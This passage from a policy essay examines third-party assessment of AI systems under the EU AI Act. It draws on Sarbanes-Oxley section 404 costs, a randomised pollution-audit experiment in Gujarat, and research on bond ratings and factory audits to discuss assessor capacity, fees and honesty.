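Hiring has to start even earlier. To certify a new product by August 2028, an assessor with a typical workload would have to begin between February and July 2027. Training takes 12 to 18 months, so notified bodies needed to recruit that assessor by July 2026 at the latest, but they laid people off in 2025.

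Two provisions ease the pressure on the supply of assessors. Existing notified bodies that qualify may temporarily assess AI in their usual products without a new designation, and product models already on sale are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. For example, stroke software that a hospital already uses won't need an AI assessment in August 2028, though its successor will.

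The rules for remote face recognition and the other biometric systems apply from 2 December 2027, eight months before those for medical devices. The temporary power doesn't cover biometric systems because no earlier product law has assessors who could take them on. If designation starts in early 2027 and takes as long as it did for devices, no notified body will be ready by December. The harmonised standards that would let providers assess themselves may not be ready either. If both are late, providers could not lawfully put new biometric systems on the market. That would amount to a ban that lawmakers did not vote for, and it would create strong pressure for another postponement.

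Team-NB predicts bottlenecks and "a failed implementation of the AI Act for medical devices". It represents companies that want designation to be quick and easy, so it has reason to exaggerate. But its forecast of the start date is easy to check, and the recent record of deadlines supports it.

### Letting AI do some of the assessing

Notified bodies could also use language models to help their existing assessors do more work. A model can read a technical file of several thousand pages and list the missing test reports, or find that the risk analysis describes an older version of the product than the clinical data does. Manufacturers could run the same checks before submitting a file. Since so many files are incomplete, this may be the cheapest way to add capacity.

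In the queue example, suppose a tool of this kind lets each of the original 400 assessors handle four files a year instead of three. They would clear the queue in about two years and five months, slightly sooner than with 200 recruits. A notified body can also buy software much faster than it can train a person.

These tools are best at the part of assessment that least needs improving, which is checking that each document exists and agrees with the others. The file alone cannot establish whether the stroke software was tested on the right patients. Manufacturers will also use the same kind of model to write files that look complete, so assessors would no longer be able to spot careless work from gaps in the paperwork. Notified bodies should therefore spend the time they save on testing the product themselves, but a body paid a fixed fee per file has more reason to take on another file.

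### Evening out the work

Lawmakers can best prevent the queue by staggering deadlines. If the law in the example required the 3,000 existing files to be submitted at 600 a year, starting with the riskiest, total submissions would never exceed 1,200 a year. The original 400 assessors could handle that without a queue or a burst of hiring. The least risky products would wait up to five years to be assessed, but with a single deadline many of them would have waited for years anyway, in no particular order.

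The EU phased its medical device deadlines only roughly by risk, with one date for the riskiest devices and another a year later for nearly everything else. The AI Act exempts models already on sale until they are redesigned, which also spreads out demand for assessments because providers redesign their products at different times. But this timing doesn't depend on risk, and the exemption gives providers a reason to keep old and possibly worse designs.

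Once lawmakers have postponed several deadlines, a promise not to do it again is not very credible. They can, however, make a delay less attractive by attaching conditions to it. The 2023 extension required manufacturers to apply and sign contracts in 2024, and applications surged as a result, but an application committed the manufacturer to very little. If the extension had depended on a complete file, notified bodies would have had work in 2025 and fewer reasons to lay people off.

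Officials could also pay for assessments during a postponement. In the example, the delay leaves 250 trained assessors idle. They could carry out trial assessments of real systems, or several of them could examine the same product to see whether they agree. This would cost public money, but so would training replacements if they left.

**Using existing bodies** works best where the AI is a small part of a familiar product. A notified body that already audits the maker of a brain scanner knows the firm, its quality system and the ways scanners fail, and needs to add someone who understands machine learning. This saves the time spent on designation, but it doesn't create new assessors. Device assessors who take on the AI requirements will have less time for devices, whose extended deadlines fall at the end of 2027 and 2028. The AI duties for products begin between those two dates, so manufacturers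 who have put off their device files may submit them just as notified bodies have to start assessing AI.

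## What mandates do to prices and to small firms

A manufacturer that needs a certificate by a fixed date can't wait for prices to fall. Its only alternative to buying one is to keep the product off the market. If 100 products need assessment this year and assessors have time for 80, fees can rise until the makers of 20 products give up. Those will be the least profitable products, which aren't necessarily the most dangerous. If assessors hold their fees steady, a queue forms instead and makers have to wait.

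Assessors may also do more work than the job needs. The boiler insurers paid for their own inspections, but an assessor who bills by the hour benefits from any extra test that lowers the risk of blame even slightly, and the client pays for it. Clients can usually object and threaten to switch assessors, but that threat doesn't work in a year when every assessor is fully booked.

Much of the cost of compliance never appears on the assessor's bill. Before an outsider can check that a firm follows its procedures, the firm has to write them down, and some firms discover that they have none. Firms do most of this work once, whereas reviews and surveillance visits recur. The first year therefore costs far more than later years, and neither is a good basis for forecasting the other.

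The best-documented example is section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It covers a company's financial controls, the routines that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts, such as a second signature on large payments. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year, which resembles the AI Act's self-assessment route. Section 404(b) adds a third party by requiring the company's outside auditor to examine the controls and give an opinion on them.

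### The $91,000 forecast

In 2003 the American securities regulator, the SEC, forecast that section 404(a) would cost companies $1.24 billion a year, or $91,000 each. The cost per company included $55,647 for 278 hours of staff time and $35,286 for outside professionals (SEC, 2003). The SEC expected many companies to pay more than that in the first year and less later.

Large companies paid far more. In Accounting Today's *FEI Survey*, 217 companies with average revenues of $5 billion reported an average cost of $4.36 million. That was 39 per cent above estimates made in 2004, so the companies had underestimated the cost too. Financial Executives International (FEI), which ran the survey, represents the people who pay these costs and had no reason to understate them.

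One critic told Congress that the SEC's forecast had been too low by a factor of 48. Coates and Srinivasan's *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), a review of research on the law, calls this criticism unfair because the forecast left out the auditor's work, which the SEC had said it could not estimate. Even without the auditors' fees, the FEI average is about $3.1 million, or 34 times the forecast.

But the SEC's forecast was an average over more than 13,000 companies, most much smaller than those in the survey. A later survey, SEC (2009), allows a fairer comparison because it includes companies that had to comply only with section 404(a). Their median cost was $162,000 and their mean $336,000. The forecast was a little over half of what a typical small company paid, but far too low for a large one.

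### Why auditors tested so much

In 2004, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress had created to oversee auditors, adopted a standard that strongly affected the auditors' share of the cost. The standard had auditors look for "significant deficiencies", meaning weaknesses with more than a remote chance of letting through an error that was "more than inconsequential".

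Grundfest (2006), in *Fixing 404*, calculated how small an expected error could be and still justify examining a control under the auditing standard. Auditors often treat an error of 5 per cent of revenue as material, and the profession had defined "inconsequential" as less than a fifth of a material amount, or 1 per cent of revenue. If "remote" means a 5 per cent chance, the expected error is 0.05 per cent of revenue, or $500,000 for a company with revenue of $1 billion. An auditor could therefore use the standard to justify examining controls that were very unlikely to cause a material error.

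Auditors had good reasons to read it that way. The public had just blamed them for missing several large frauds, and they faced lawsuits they could not fully insure against. Extra testing protected them and earned them more fees from the client. Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, compared this to defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests to avoid being sued. He wanted the PCAOB to penalise wasteful audits as well as careless ones, but doubted that it would make the wasteful ones a priority.

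The PCAOB's *Report on the Initial Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005) describes a first year in which auditors were short of trained staff and time. Many companies were documenting their controls for the first time, although the law had required them to have controls since 1977. In most of the audits that PCAOB inspectors reviewed, the auditors had checked the accounts and the controls separately instead of using the same evidence for both. Many had also tested every area in much the same way, so they did too much work where the risk was low and sometimes too little where it was high.

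### The 2007 standard and the fall in cost

In June 2007 the PCAOB replaced the standard with *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007). Under the new standard, auditors begin with the company as a whole, identify where a material error is most likely, and choose which controls to test on that basis. It also puts more emphasis on fraud by managers.

The new standard relaxed some compulsory steps. The old one required "walkthroughs", in which the auditor follows a transaction through the company's systems from start to finish. The PCAOB found that auditors may have performed some walkthroughs just to meet the requirement, without learning what they were supposed to. The new standard specifies what the auditor must understand and allows other ways of learning it.

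FEI's surveys show how the average cost of section 404 changed over the first four years.

| Financial year | Average cost per company |
|---|---|
| 2004 | $4.36 million |
| 2005 | $3.8 million |
| 2006 | $2.9 million |
| 2007 | $1.7 million |

Different companies answered each year, so the exact changes mean little. Still, the average had fallen by about a third before the new standard existed. Financial Executives International's *FEI Survey* for 2006 attributes that year's fall to managers and describes auditors' fees as "virtually unchanged". Companies had learned to do their own part more cheaply and kept the savings. Auditors had presumably also learned to work more cheaply, but had less reason to pass the savings on.

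Auditors' fees for this work seem to have fallen after the reforms. In the SEC's 2009 survey, the average total cost for companies subject to both parts of section 404 dropped by 19 per cent, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. The part of the audit fee that companies attributed to controls dropped by 21 per cent, to $652,000.

That last figure is less reliable than it looks because auditors normally charge one fee for the whole audit, so the company has to guess how much of it went on controls. Financial Executives International's *FEI Survey* (2008) found that total audit fees rose slightly to $3.6 million in the same year that the reported cost of section 404 fell to $1.7 million. Some of the apparent saving may be cost that moved to another part of the same bill.

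Small companies benefited least. The SEC found that the average cost fell from $769,000 to $690,000 for companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million, but the drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Companies near the threshold

Those small companies mostly did not have to buy an audit of their controls. The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies below the $75 million threshold, and Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. A company with publicly held shares worth $74 million differs little from one at $76 million, so comparing companies just above and just below the threshold helps separate the effect of the law from other changes after Enron.

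Iliev (2010) made this comparison in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*. Its main result, as Coates and Srinivasan report it, is that compliance in 2004 raised audit fees by 86 per cent, or about $528,000 for an average company worth around $135 million. Iliev also found that complying lowered the market value of small companies on balance, which suggests that investors expected the costs to exceed the benefits. The study covers only the first and most expensive year, and its method cannot establish what happened at large companies.

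Accounting professors McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited extended the comparison to 2015 and summarised the results on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Over the whole period, companies subject to section 404(b) paid about 50 per cent more in audit fees than similar exempt ones. The gap did not shrink in the second year, although regulators had expected it to. It narrowed in 2009 and 2010 but was back to roughly its early level from 2011, after regulators pressed auditors to test controls more thoroughly. For companies of this size, the savings from the 2007 standard seem to have been small or temporary.

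More recent figures are lower. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 98 companies that outgrew the exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year they lost it. Fees rose by $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay for a trial run, and by $47,000 the year after. Auditors now know how to do this work. Companies losing the exemption also tend to be larger than the ones Iliev studied, because most companies with revenue under $100 million have been exempt since 2020. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all American companies.

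Compliance costs grow more slowly than revenue. GAO cites a survey in which companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent between $1 million and $1.3 million a year internally, and those above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. On those figures, a company with revenue of $1 billion could spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, about eleven times the share that a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend (0.009 per cent).

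### Whether high early prices bought quality

Defenders of a mandate can argue that good assessment is expensive and that early spending pays for overdue fixes. This is largely right about the companies' own spending. Coates and Srinivasan point out that many companies were catching up on controls they should already have had. The 1977 law required those controls, so it makes little sense to blame the 2002 law for their cost. Audit fees had also been rising before 2002, and some of the early spending was an investment that would bring benefits for many years.

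The argument is weaker for the auditors' fees. The PCAOB found that first-year audits were often less effective and less efficient than it had intended. Both problems arose because auditors spent hours on low-risk controls that they could have spent on high-risk ones.

But low prices don't necessarily mean that assessors have become efficient. Regulators believed that companies had grown less attentive to their controls in the years before 2010, so the low fees of 2009 and 2010 may partly reflect careless work. Stricter oversight can then push costs up without any change in the rules. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that, under the same standard, auditors spent 3,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024. The member said the audit fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million over that period, although the company had not grown nearly that much.

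A regulator that wants to know whether clients are getting value can't rely on fees alone and has to look at which tests the assessors ran and what they found.

### An exemption that kept growing

In 2011, SEC accountants studied whether to extend the exemption to medium-sized companies and advised against it. Claims Journal (2011) reports that they thought the benefits to investors outweighed the costs, which had been falling. A year later, Congress exempted "emerging growth companies", many of them far above the old threshold, for up to five years. In 2020, the SEC added the exemption for companies with low revenue.

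In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much larger exemption. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026) explains that only companies whose publicly held shares had been worth at least $2 billion for two years in a row would need an auditor's opinion on their controls. The SEC estimates that about 81 per cent of public companies would be exempt, according to the National Law Review. These companies account for only 6.5 per cent of the value of publicly held shares, so the audits would still cover most of investors' money, but most of the auditors' potential clients would not have to buy one.

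*Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (2024) reports that few exempt companies buy the audit voluntarily, and suggests that they don't think it is worth the cost. The audit might still be worth the cost to their shareholders, even if managers would rather avoid it.

A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay small. Coates and Srinivasan cite evidence that some kept their market value down to remain exempt. Mondaq's *Section 404(b) Auditor Attestation* describes a study that estimated the costs of exemptions at $719 million in weaker operating performance, because companies left faulty controls unrepaired, and $935 million in delayed falls in share prices. The second figure is mostly a transfer from people who bought shares before the price fell to those who sold to them.

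Size may also be the wrong test. Allen (2025) argued in evidence to Congress that the audit requirement may reduce innovation at young companies whatever their size. Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens* reports that the head of Arcutis, a maker of skin treatments founded in 2016, told the same hearing that the company had spent $11 million so far on section 404(b). An earlier study described by Coates and Srinivasan gives some reason for doubt, because it found that investment fell by similar amounts at small companies above and below the $75 million threshold, and that the decline had begun before the law.

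Exempting AI providers because they are small would be hard to defend. Small companies hold a small share of investors' money, so exempting them from rules that protect investors exposes investors to limited losses. But a firm with three employees could sell a CV sorter that ranks millions of applicants. If lawmakers want to exempt some providers, they would do better to consider how many people a system affects than how much revenue its provider earns.

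Article 62 of the AI Act requires notified bodies to lower their fees in proportion to a provider's size, but the Act doesn't exempt small providers from assessment. A small provider's system can take just as long to test as a large one's, so the notified body has to charge its large clients more or accept a loss. When it has more work than it can handle, it may prefer to turn small clients away.

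### Medical devices that leave the market

Device makers under the EU's 2017 rules often need separate assessments for different products, so the cost falls hardest on products that sell in small numbers. Suppose a certificate costs a manufacturer €60,000 over its five-year life, including staff time, and each device sold earns €100 before that expense. The manufacturer has to sell 120 devices a year to recover the cost. A device for a rare condition may not sell that many, even if it is safe.

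This helps explain why more than half of device companies have cut their product ranges. Eglovitch reports that a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission attributed the cuts to the complexity of the rules and also found that investment in devices had fallen.

Notified bodies withdrew 1,090 certificates in 2025, roughly one for every fifteen they had issued under the new rules by the end of that year. Some manufacturers had financial difficulties or stopped making the product, but others failed their assessments, refused audits or moved to another notified body, so high costs do not explain all of the withdrawals.

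EU law requires notified bodies to publish their standard fees, but a manufacturer's final bill also depends on how many hours the assessment takes. Incomplete files add to those hours, and according to Team-NB, 65 per cent of files under the device regulation lack at least half of the required information. Small manufacturers are probably hit hardest, since few can afford a department just to prepare files.

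A count of products withdrawn after a mandate does not show whether the withdrawals did harm. Losing a medical device may protect patients if the device was poor, or harm them if it was good and had no substitute. Similarly, after Sarbanes-Oxley, 370 American companies gave up their public reporting duties between 2002 and 2004, compared with 114 in the four years from 1998 to 2001. Coates and Srinivasan note that these companies tended to have weaker accounts and to be closer to financial distress, so investors may have been better off without some of them.

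### What the AI Act may cost

The main official estimates of the AI Act's compliance costs date from 2021, before the law was final or any of its harmonised standards existed. The Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies produced them for the Commission. They took a typical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, estimated how long each compliance task would take, and multiplied the time by a wage. They put the cost of meeting the requirements at about €29,000 per system, or 17 per cent of its development cost.

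The Commission's own summary gave a much lower figure of €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. This is largely because the Commission assumed that providers would do much of the work without a law, and counted human oversight as a cost to the system's users.

A provider without a quality management system would also have to create one. The 2021 study estimated that this would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. Over the first five years, that averages about €110,000 to €137,000 a year, which is 11 to 14 per cent of sales for a start-up with annual sales of €1 million, but little more than 0.1 per cent for a company with sales of €100 million. Whether a firm already has such a system therefore affects its costs more than an assessor's likely fees.

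The history of section 404 is a reason to doubt the Commission's lower figure. American companies had been required to have financial controls for a quarter of a century before section 404, yet many had never written them down. AI providers have had no comparable duty, so fewer are likely to have the records that the estimate depends on.

Vague wording could also add to the cost. The AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, so a notified body has to decide how much testing is enough, much as auditors did in 2004 with "more than a remote likelihood". A notified body that fears losing its designation may decide to test everything, and the PCAOB needed three years to correct that problem in a single standard.

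These risks differ between the two products described earlier. A notified body decides when the stroke software has been tested enough, so its maker's costs could easily exceed the forecast. The maker of the CV sorter judges its own work and pays no assessor. In the SEC's 2009 survey, the auditor's opinion cost companies about as much as their own assessments, which suggests that leaving out the third party could save around half. The CV sorter's maker could save still more by doing its own checks badly, which would bring its costs below the forecast.

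## Whether assessors chosen and paid by their clients report truthfully

A notified body that finds a serious fault in a client's product can refuse the certificate and risk losing the client, or issue it and hope that nobody notices. An assessor may therefore run thorough, expensive tests and still mislead the public about what it found.

Suppose the client is worth *F* in future fees and has a probability *l* of leaving if it gets a bad report. A false report carries a penalty *P*, and the authorities detect it with probability *d*. An assessor that cares only about money reports the fault if

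*d* × *P* > *l* × *F*

Whether an assessor reports truthfully can depend on how often the authorities detect false reports. In an illustrative case, a client is worth €250,000 in future fees and has a 60 per cent chance of leaving if the assessor reports honestly, so an honest report costs the assessor €150,000 on average. If the penalty for a false report is €1 million, the assessor lies when the authorities detect fewer than 15 per cent of false reports and tells the truth when they detect more. Lying costs €20,000 on average at a detection rate of 2 per cent, and €200,000 at 20 per cent.

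A bigger penalty could also deter false reports, but with 2 per cent detection it would have to exceed €7.5 million, and many assessors would go bankrupt before paying that. Lawmakers can also reduce *l*. If an authority assigns the assessor and the client can't leave, *l* is zero, and even a 2 per cent risk of detection is enough to keep the assessor honest unless the client offers a bribe. The bribe would have to be a little over €20,000 at 2 per cent detection and more than €200,000 at 20 per cent.

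The model also suggests that assessors become less honest when work is scarce. A fully booked notified body loses little by being strict because it can replace a lost client within weeks. One that is laying off staff, as many were in 2025, has more reason to keep every client.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its air emissions and wastewater, and sent a report to the state's pollution control board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

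The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Auditors had to requalify every two years and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed a false report could lose its certification, which would also void its reports on other plants. These safeguards did not work well. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that regulators, auditors and plants all said the system produced unreliable information. A proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants reported paying an average of 24,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

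The researchers worked with the pollution control board to test new auditing rules in an experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then backchecked 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They visited unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same spot. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept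 the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might do so. This gave the researchers an independent measurement to compare with the auditor's own, which almost nobody who studies auditing has.

### What the backchecks found

The clearest case was dust from boiler chimneys, where the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the old rules reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit, and they placed 73 per cent of plants just inside it, at 75 to 100 per cent of the permitted level. The backchecks found only 19 per cent of plants in that band and 59 per cent over the limit. If the cluster had come from plants saving money by cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, the backchecks would have shown it too.

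Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old rules falsely showed the plant as compliant. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, but auditors working under them still placed 39 per cent of dust readings just inside the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the backchecks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant under the new rules. Firms that had been willing to invent readings for one client were reporting non-compliant readings for another, so the improvement can't be due only to better firms signing up for the new scheme.

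Plants responded to the new rules by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, puts the fall at 28 per cent.

Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could have been due to chance. The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. So a plant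 slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The size of the average effect also depends on extreme readings from a few plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the effect, to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

Auditors whom clients chose and paid lied, and they reported more honestly when the arrangement changed, which is strong evidence for one of the sceptics' claims. Pollution then fell, which is strong evidence against their other claim, that the audits didn't measure anything that mattered.

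### Four changes in one package

Nobody knows which of the changes produced the result. The researchers introduced them together because they had too few plants to test each one separately and doubted that some would work alone. Even with backchecks, an auditor has a reason to be lenient if it needs plants to hire it again. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. And an auditor whom nobody checks can pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. The failed steamboat inspections of 1838 fit this reasoning, because judges appointed the inspectors but nobody repeated their work.

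The timing of the changes hints at their separate effects. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution they reported at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports from the other plants stayed roughly level. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those plants too. The researchers did not randomise either comparison, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

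The old system already had rotation and the threat of losing certification, which many reformers would put near the top of their list, but these were not enough. Rotation did not make auditors independent, because a reputation for leniency helped them win new plants as well as keep current ones. The threat of losing certification was weak because, although the penalty *P* was large, the probability of detection *d* was close to zero. A law with strict independence rules for assessors may achieve just as little if nobody repeats their measurements.

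More government inspection is not an obvious substitute for private assessors. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the project's funder, describes a parallel experiment that doubled official inspections at some plants from two to four a year. Officials cited those plants for more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no clear fall in pollution. That may have more to do with how slowly the board punished violations than with who found them.

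The reform's benefits seem to have exceeded its costs. The researchers tentatively estimate that it cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. The cost figure includes what plants spent on equipment to reduce pollution, but not the expense of running it.

### From experiment to policy

Gujarat extended the new arrangement to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither they nor officials can influence who audits a plant, and plants pay a fixed price. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped fund the experiment, adds that academic auditors recheck the work. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* also mentions the assignment and rechecks. None of these accounts mentions the accuracy bonus, so the state appears to have adopted most of the package without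 the part with the best separate evidence.

No one seems to have repeated the experiment elsewhere, or to have measured how often auditors in Gujarat have filed false reports since 2015. The closest thing to a follow-up is a review by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), of environmental audit reports on 26 industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19. CAG's *Other important issues* (2022) describes mismatches between the auditors' air readings and those from official inspections and continuous monitors. Only six of the reports estimated a plant's total emissions, and five of those estimates were calculated incorrectly. The pollution control board had not raised the missing figures with the auditors, and it kept the reports from the public. CAG concluded that these failings had defeated the scheme's purpose.

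This does not mean that the auditors had gone back to lying. CAG does not report whether their readings were too low or too high, and it looked at power stations, refineries and other large plants, while the experiment covered small and medium-sized ones. But this does suggest that an honest auditor is of limited use to a regulator that doesn't read the reports. The board had lost staff while the number of plants it supervised more than tripled.

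3ie reports that India's 2018 clean air programme encouraged other states to copy the scheme, and that the American environmental regulator cited the study in guidance on independent verification. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) then issued national rules under which auditors are assigned at random. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and two clauses still refer to audits that a project's owner assigns, which could let owners choose their own auditors again. As Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out, the rules also don't require anyone to publish the audit reports. In March 2026 the ministry put the National Productivity Council, a government body, in charge of certifying auditors, but the council has not yet issued the application forms.

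### Bond ratings and factory audits

Researchers have found a similar pattern in very different industries, so the evidence does not rest only on pollution audits in one Indian state, which could be unusual. Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until the 1970s, American agencies sold their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, but its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), did not do so until 1974.

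*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While investors were still paying S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The comparison with Moody's helps rule out a change in the economy as the cause, because that should have affected both agencies' ratings.

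S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because the issuer was likely to pay high fees or because the bond was of lower quality. The inequality predicts this, since *F* is larger for a big client and a weak borrower has more reason to shop around. Higher ratings are not always less accurate, however, because issuers that pay for a rating may also share more information, and some of the earlier, lower ratings could have been too harsh.

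Later research on ratings is consistent with this. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency that charges issuers with one that charges investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. They also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that within a single agency, the staff who monitored complex debt securities after the sale judged them more accurately than the more commercially minded staff who first rated them.

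In factory audits, the number of violations reported varies with who the auditors are as well as who pays them. Clothing and electronics brands often require their suppliers to undergo audits for problems such as child labour and unsafe buildings. Sometimes the brand pays the auditor and sometimes the factory does. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid. Audit teams also reported fewer when a member had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men.

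Without backchecks, the researchers could not know the true number of violations. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run, although the study allowed for many differences between factories. Even so, the findings on training and experience suggest that an assessor whom a regulator assigns and pays may report everything it sees and still miss most of what is wrong.

### Repeating an AI assessment

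The Gujarat experiment relied on backchecks, which only work if a second person can repeat the first one's measurement. In one respect this should be easier with software than with smoke. By the time the engineering college arrived, the smoke that the auditor had measured was gone and the plant might have been burning different fuel. But a regulator could require the maker of the stroke software to deposit a copy of the version that the notified body tested, and another assessor could then run it on the same scans. If the first assessor reported finding 93 per cent of strokes and the second finds 86 per cent, someone has made a mistake or invented a number.

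That check would not catch an assessor who had deliberately chosen easy scans. To catch that, the second assessor needs new scans, but then the two results can differ by chance. Suppose the software finds 90 per cent of strokes, and two honest assessors each test it on a separate set of 100 scans that show a stroke. Their results will differ by seven points or more about one time in eight. With 1,000 scans each, a gap that large would almost never happen. A regulator without that many scans could still average an assessor's errors over dozens of assessments, because honest mistakes should go in both directions, while lenient ones should favour the client.

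Language models are harder to backcheck. Their answers vary from one run to the next, and a provider that builds on another company's model may be unable to deposit a copy. That company might also change or withdraw the model before the backcheck. An assessor would therefore have to keep full records of its tests, and a regulator would have to backcheck within days.

Much of an assessment under the AI Act requires judgment rather than measurement. A notified body has to judge whether the provider identified the right risks and whether, for example, a radiologist can realistically overrule the software. Two honest assessors could disagree on both. If their pay depended on matching a second assessor's backcheck, they would have an incentive to guess that assessor's opinion. Paying assessors for accuracy therefore suits only the parts of an assessment that have a fixed test method, and few such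 methods exist yet.

Judgement also leaves room for bias that the assessor isn't aware of. Duflo and colleagues cite an argument by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Auditors in Gujarat who invented dust readings knew they were doing it, so the threat of a backcheck could deter them. But an assessor who has worked with an AI provider for years may sincerely believe that its system's accuracy is "appropriate", and a penalty can't deter people who think they are telling the truth. Keeping clients from choosing their assessors may therefore matter more for AI than it did in Gujarat.

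### Who would assign the assessors

The EU has already taken a first step by letting the Commission's AI Office appoint the notified body for a few AI systems. This removes the threat that the provider will hire a different assessor, but independent appointment is only one of the changes tested in Gujarat.

Extending the idea to all third-party assessments would raise practical problems that the researchers in Gujarat did not have. Most of their plants were textile mills that needed much the same measurements, so one flat fee could cover nearly all of them. One AI system might take two weeks to assess and another six months. Assessors will skip work if the authority sets the fee too low, and providers will overpay if it sets the fee too high. The authority could use several price bands or fix an hourly rate, but an assessor that charges by the hour has a reason to work slowly.

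Random assignment also needs enough qualified assessors. If only two notified bodies can assess emotion recognition, a provider will soon learn how strict each one is, and each will know it is likely to assess that provider again. A national authority would have fewer assessors to choose from than the Commission, which could draw on all of Europe.

Getting to know a new client also takes time, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning assessors for longer than a year where this is expensive. Suppose an assessor needs 200 hours to understand a provider's systems and another 100 hours a year to assess them. Changing the assessor every year would take 300 hours a year, compared with about 167 for every three years and 140 for every five. Most of the saving comes from the first two extra years, and the factory audits suggest that familiarity may start to make assessors less critical after three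 years. A fixed term of about three years, which neither side can end early or renew, looks like a reasonable compromise.

**Whether firms would accept assigned assessors** depends largely on whether they have a choice. In Gujarat, 70 per cent of the plants with assigned auditors submitted a report in each year, compared with 74 per cent of the other plants in the first year and 64 per cent in the second, so assignment did not visibly drive plants away. But the law also allowed the board to close a plant that failed to submit a report. AI providers would object that an assigned assessor might also work for a competitor, or might not be trustworthy with a valuable model. Those concerns are fair, and a provider could be allowed to reject an assessor for a specific conflict of interest. It should not be allowed to reject one without giving a reason, since it could keep doing so until it got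 a lenient one.

Developers of frontier AI have had much more power over their assessors. Brundage and colleagues report that in early 2026, developers took part voluntarily and negotiated confidential contracts that often limited what assessors could publish. An assessor that embarrassed a developer risked losing access to its next model. This pressure would exist even if a charity paid the full fee, because access matters as much as fees to a small group of specialists. In the model, this pressure belongs in *F*. To be independent, these assessors would therefore need a legal right of access that the developer could not withdraw after a bad report, as well as a payment pool.

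### A levy, an insurer or the state

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the client pay the assessor, including payment by insurers, a pool run by a regulator, an industry levy and payments from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They consider insurers and regulators especially worth studying, but they recommend no particular model because there is so little evidence. The experiment in Gujarat provides some, but research money funded its pool, so it did not test any of the ways a government might fund one.

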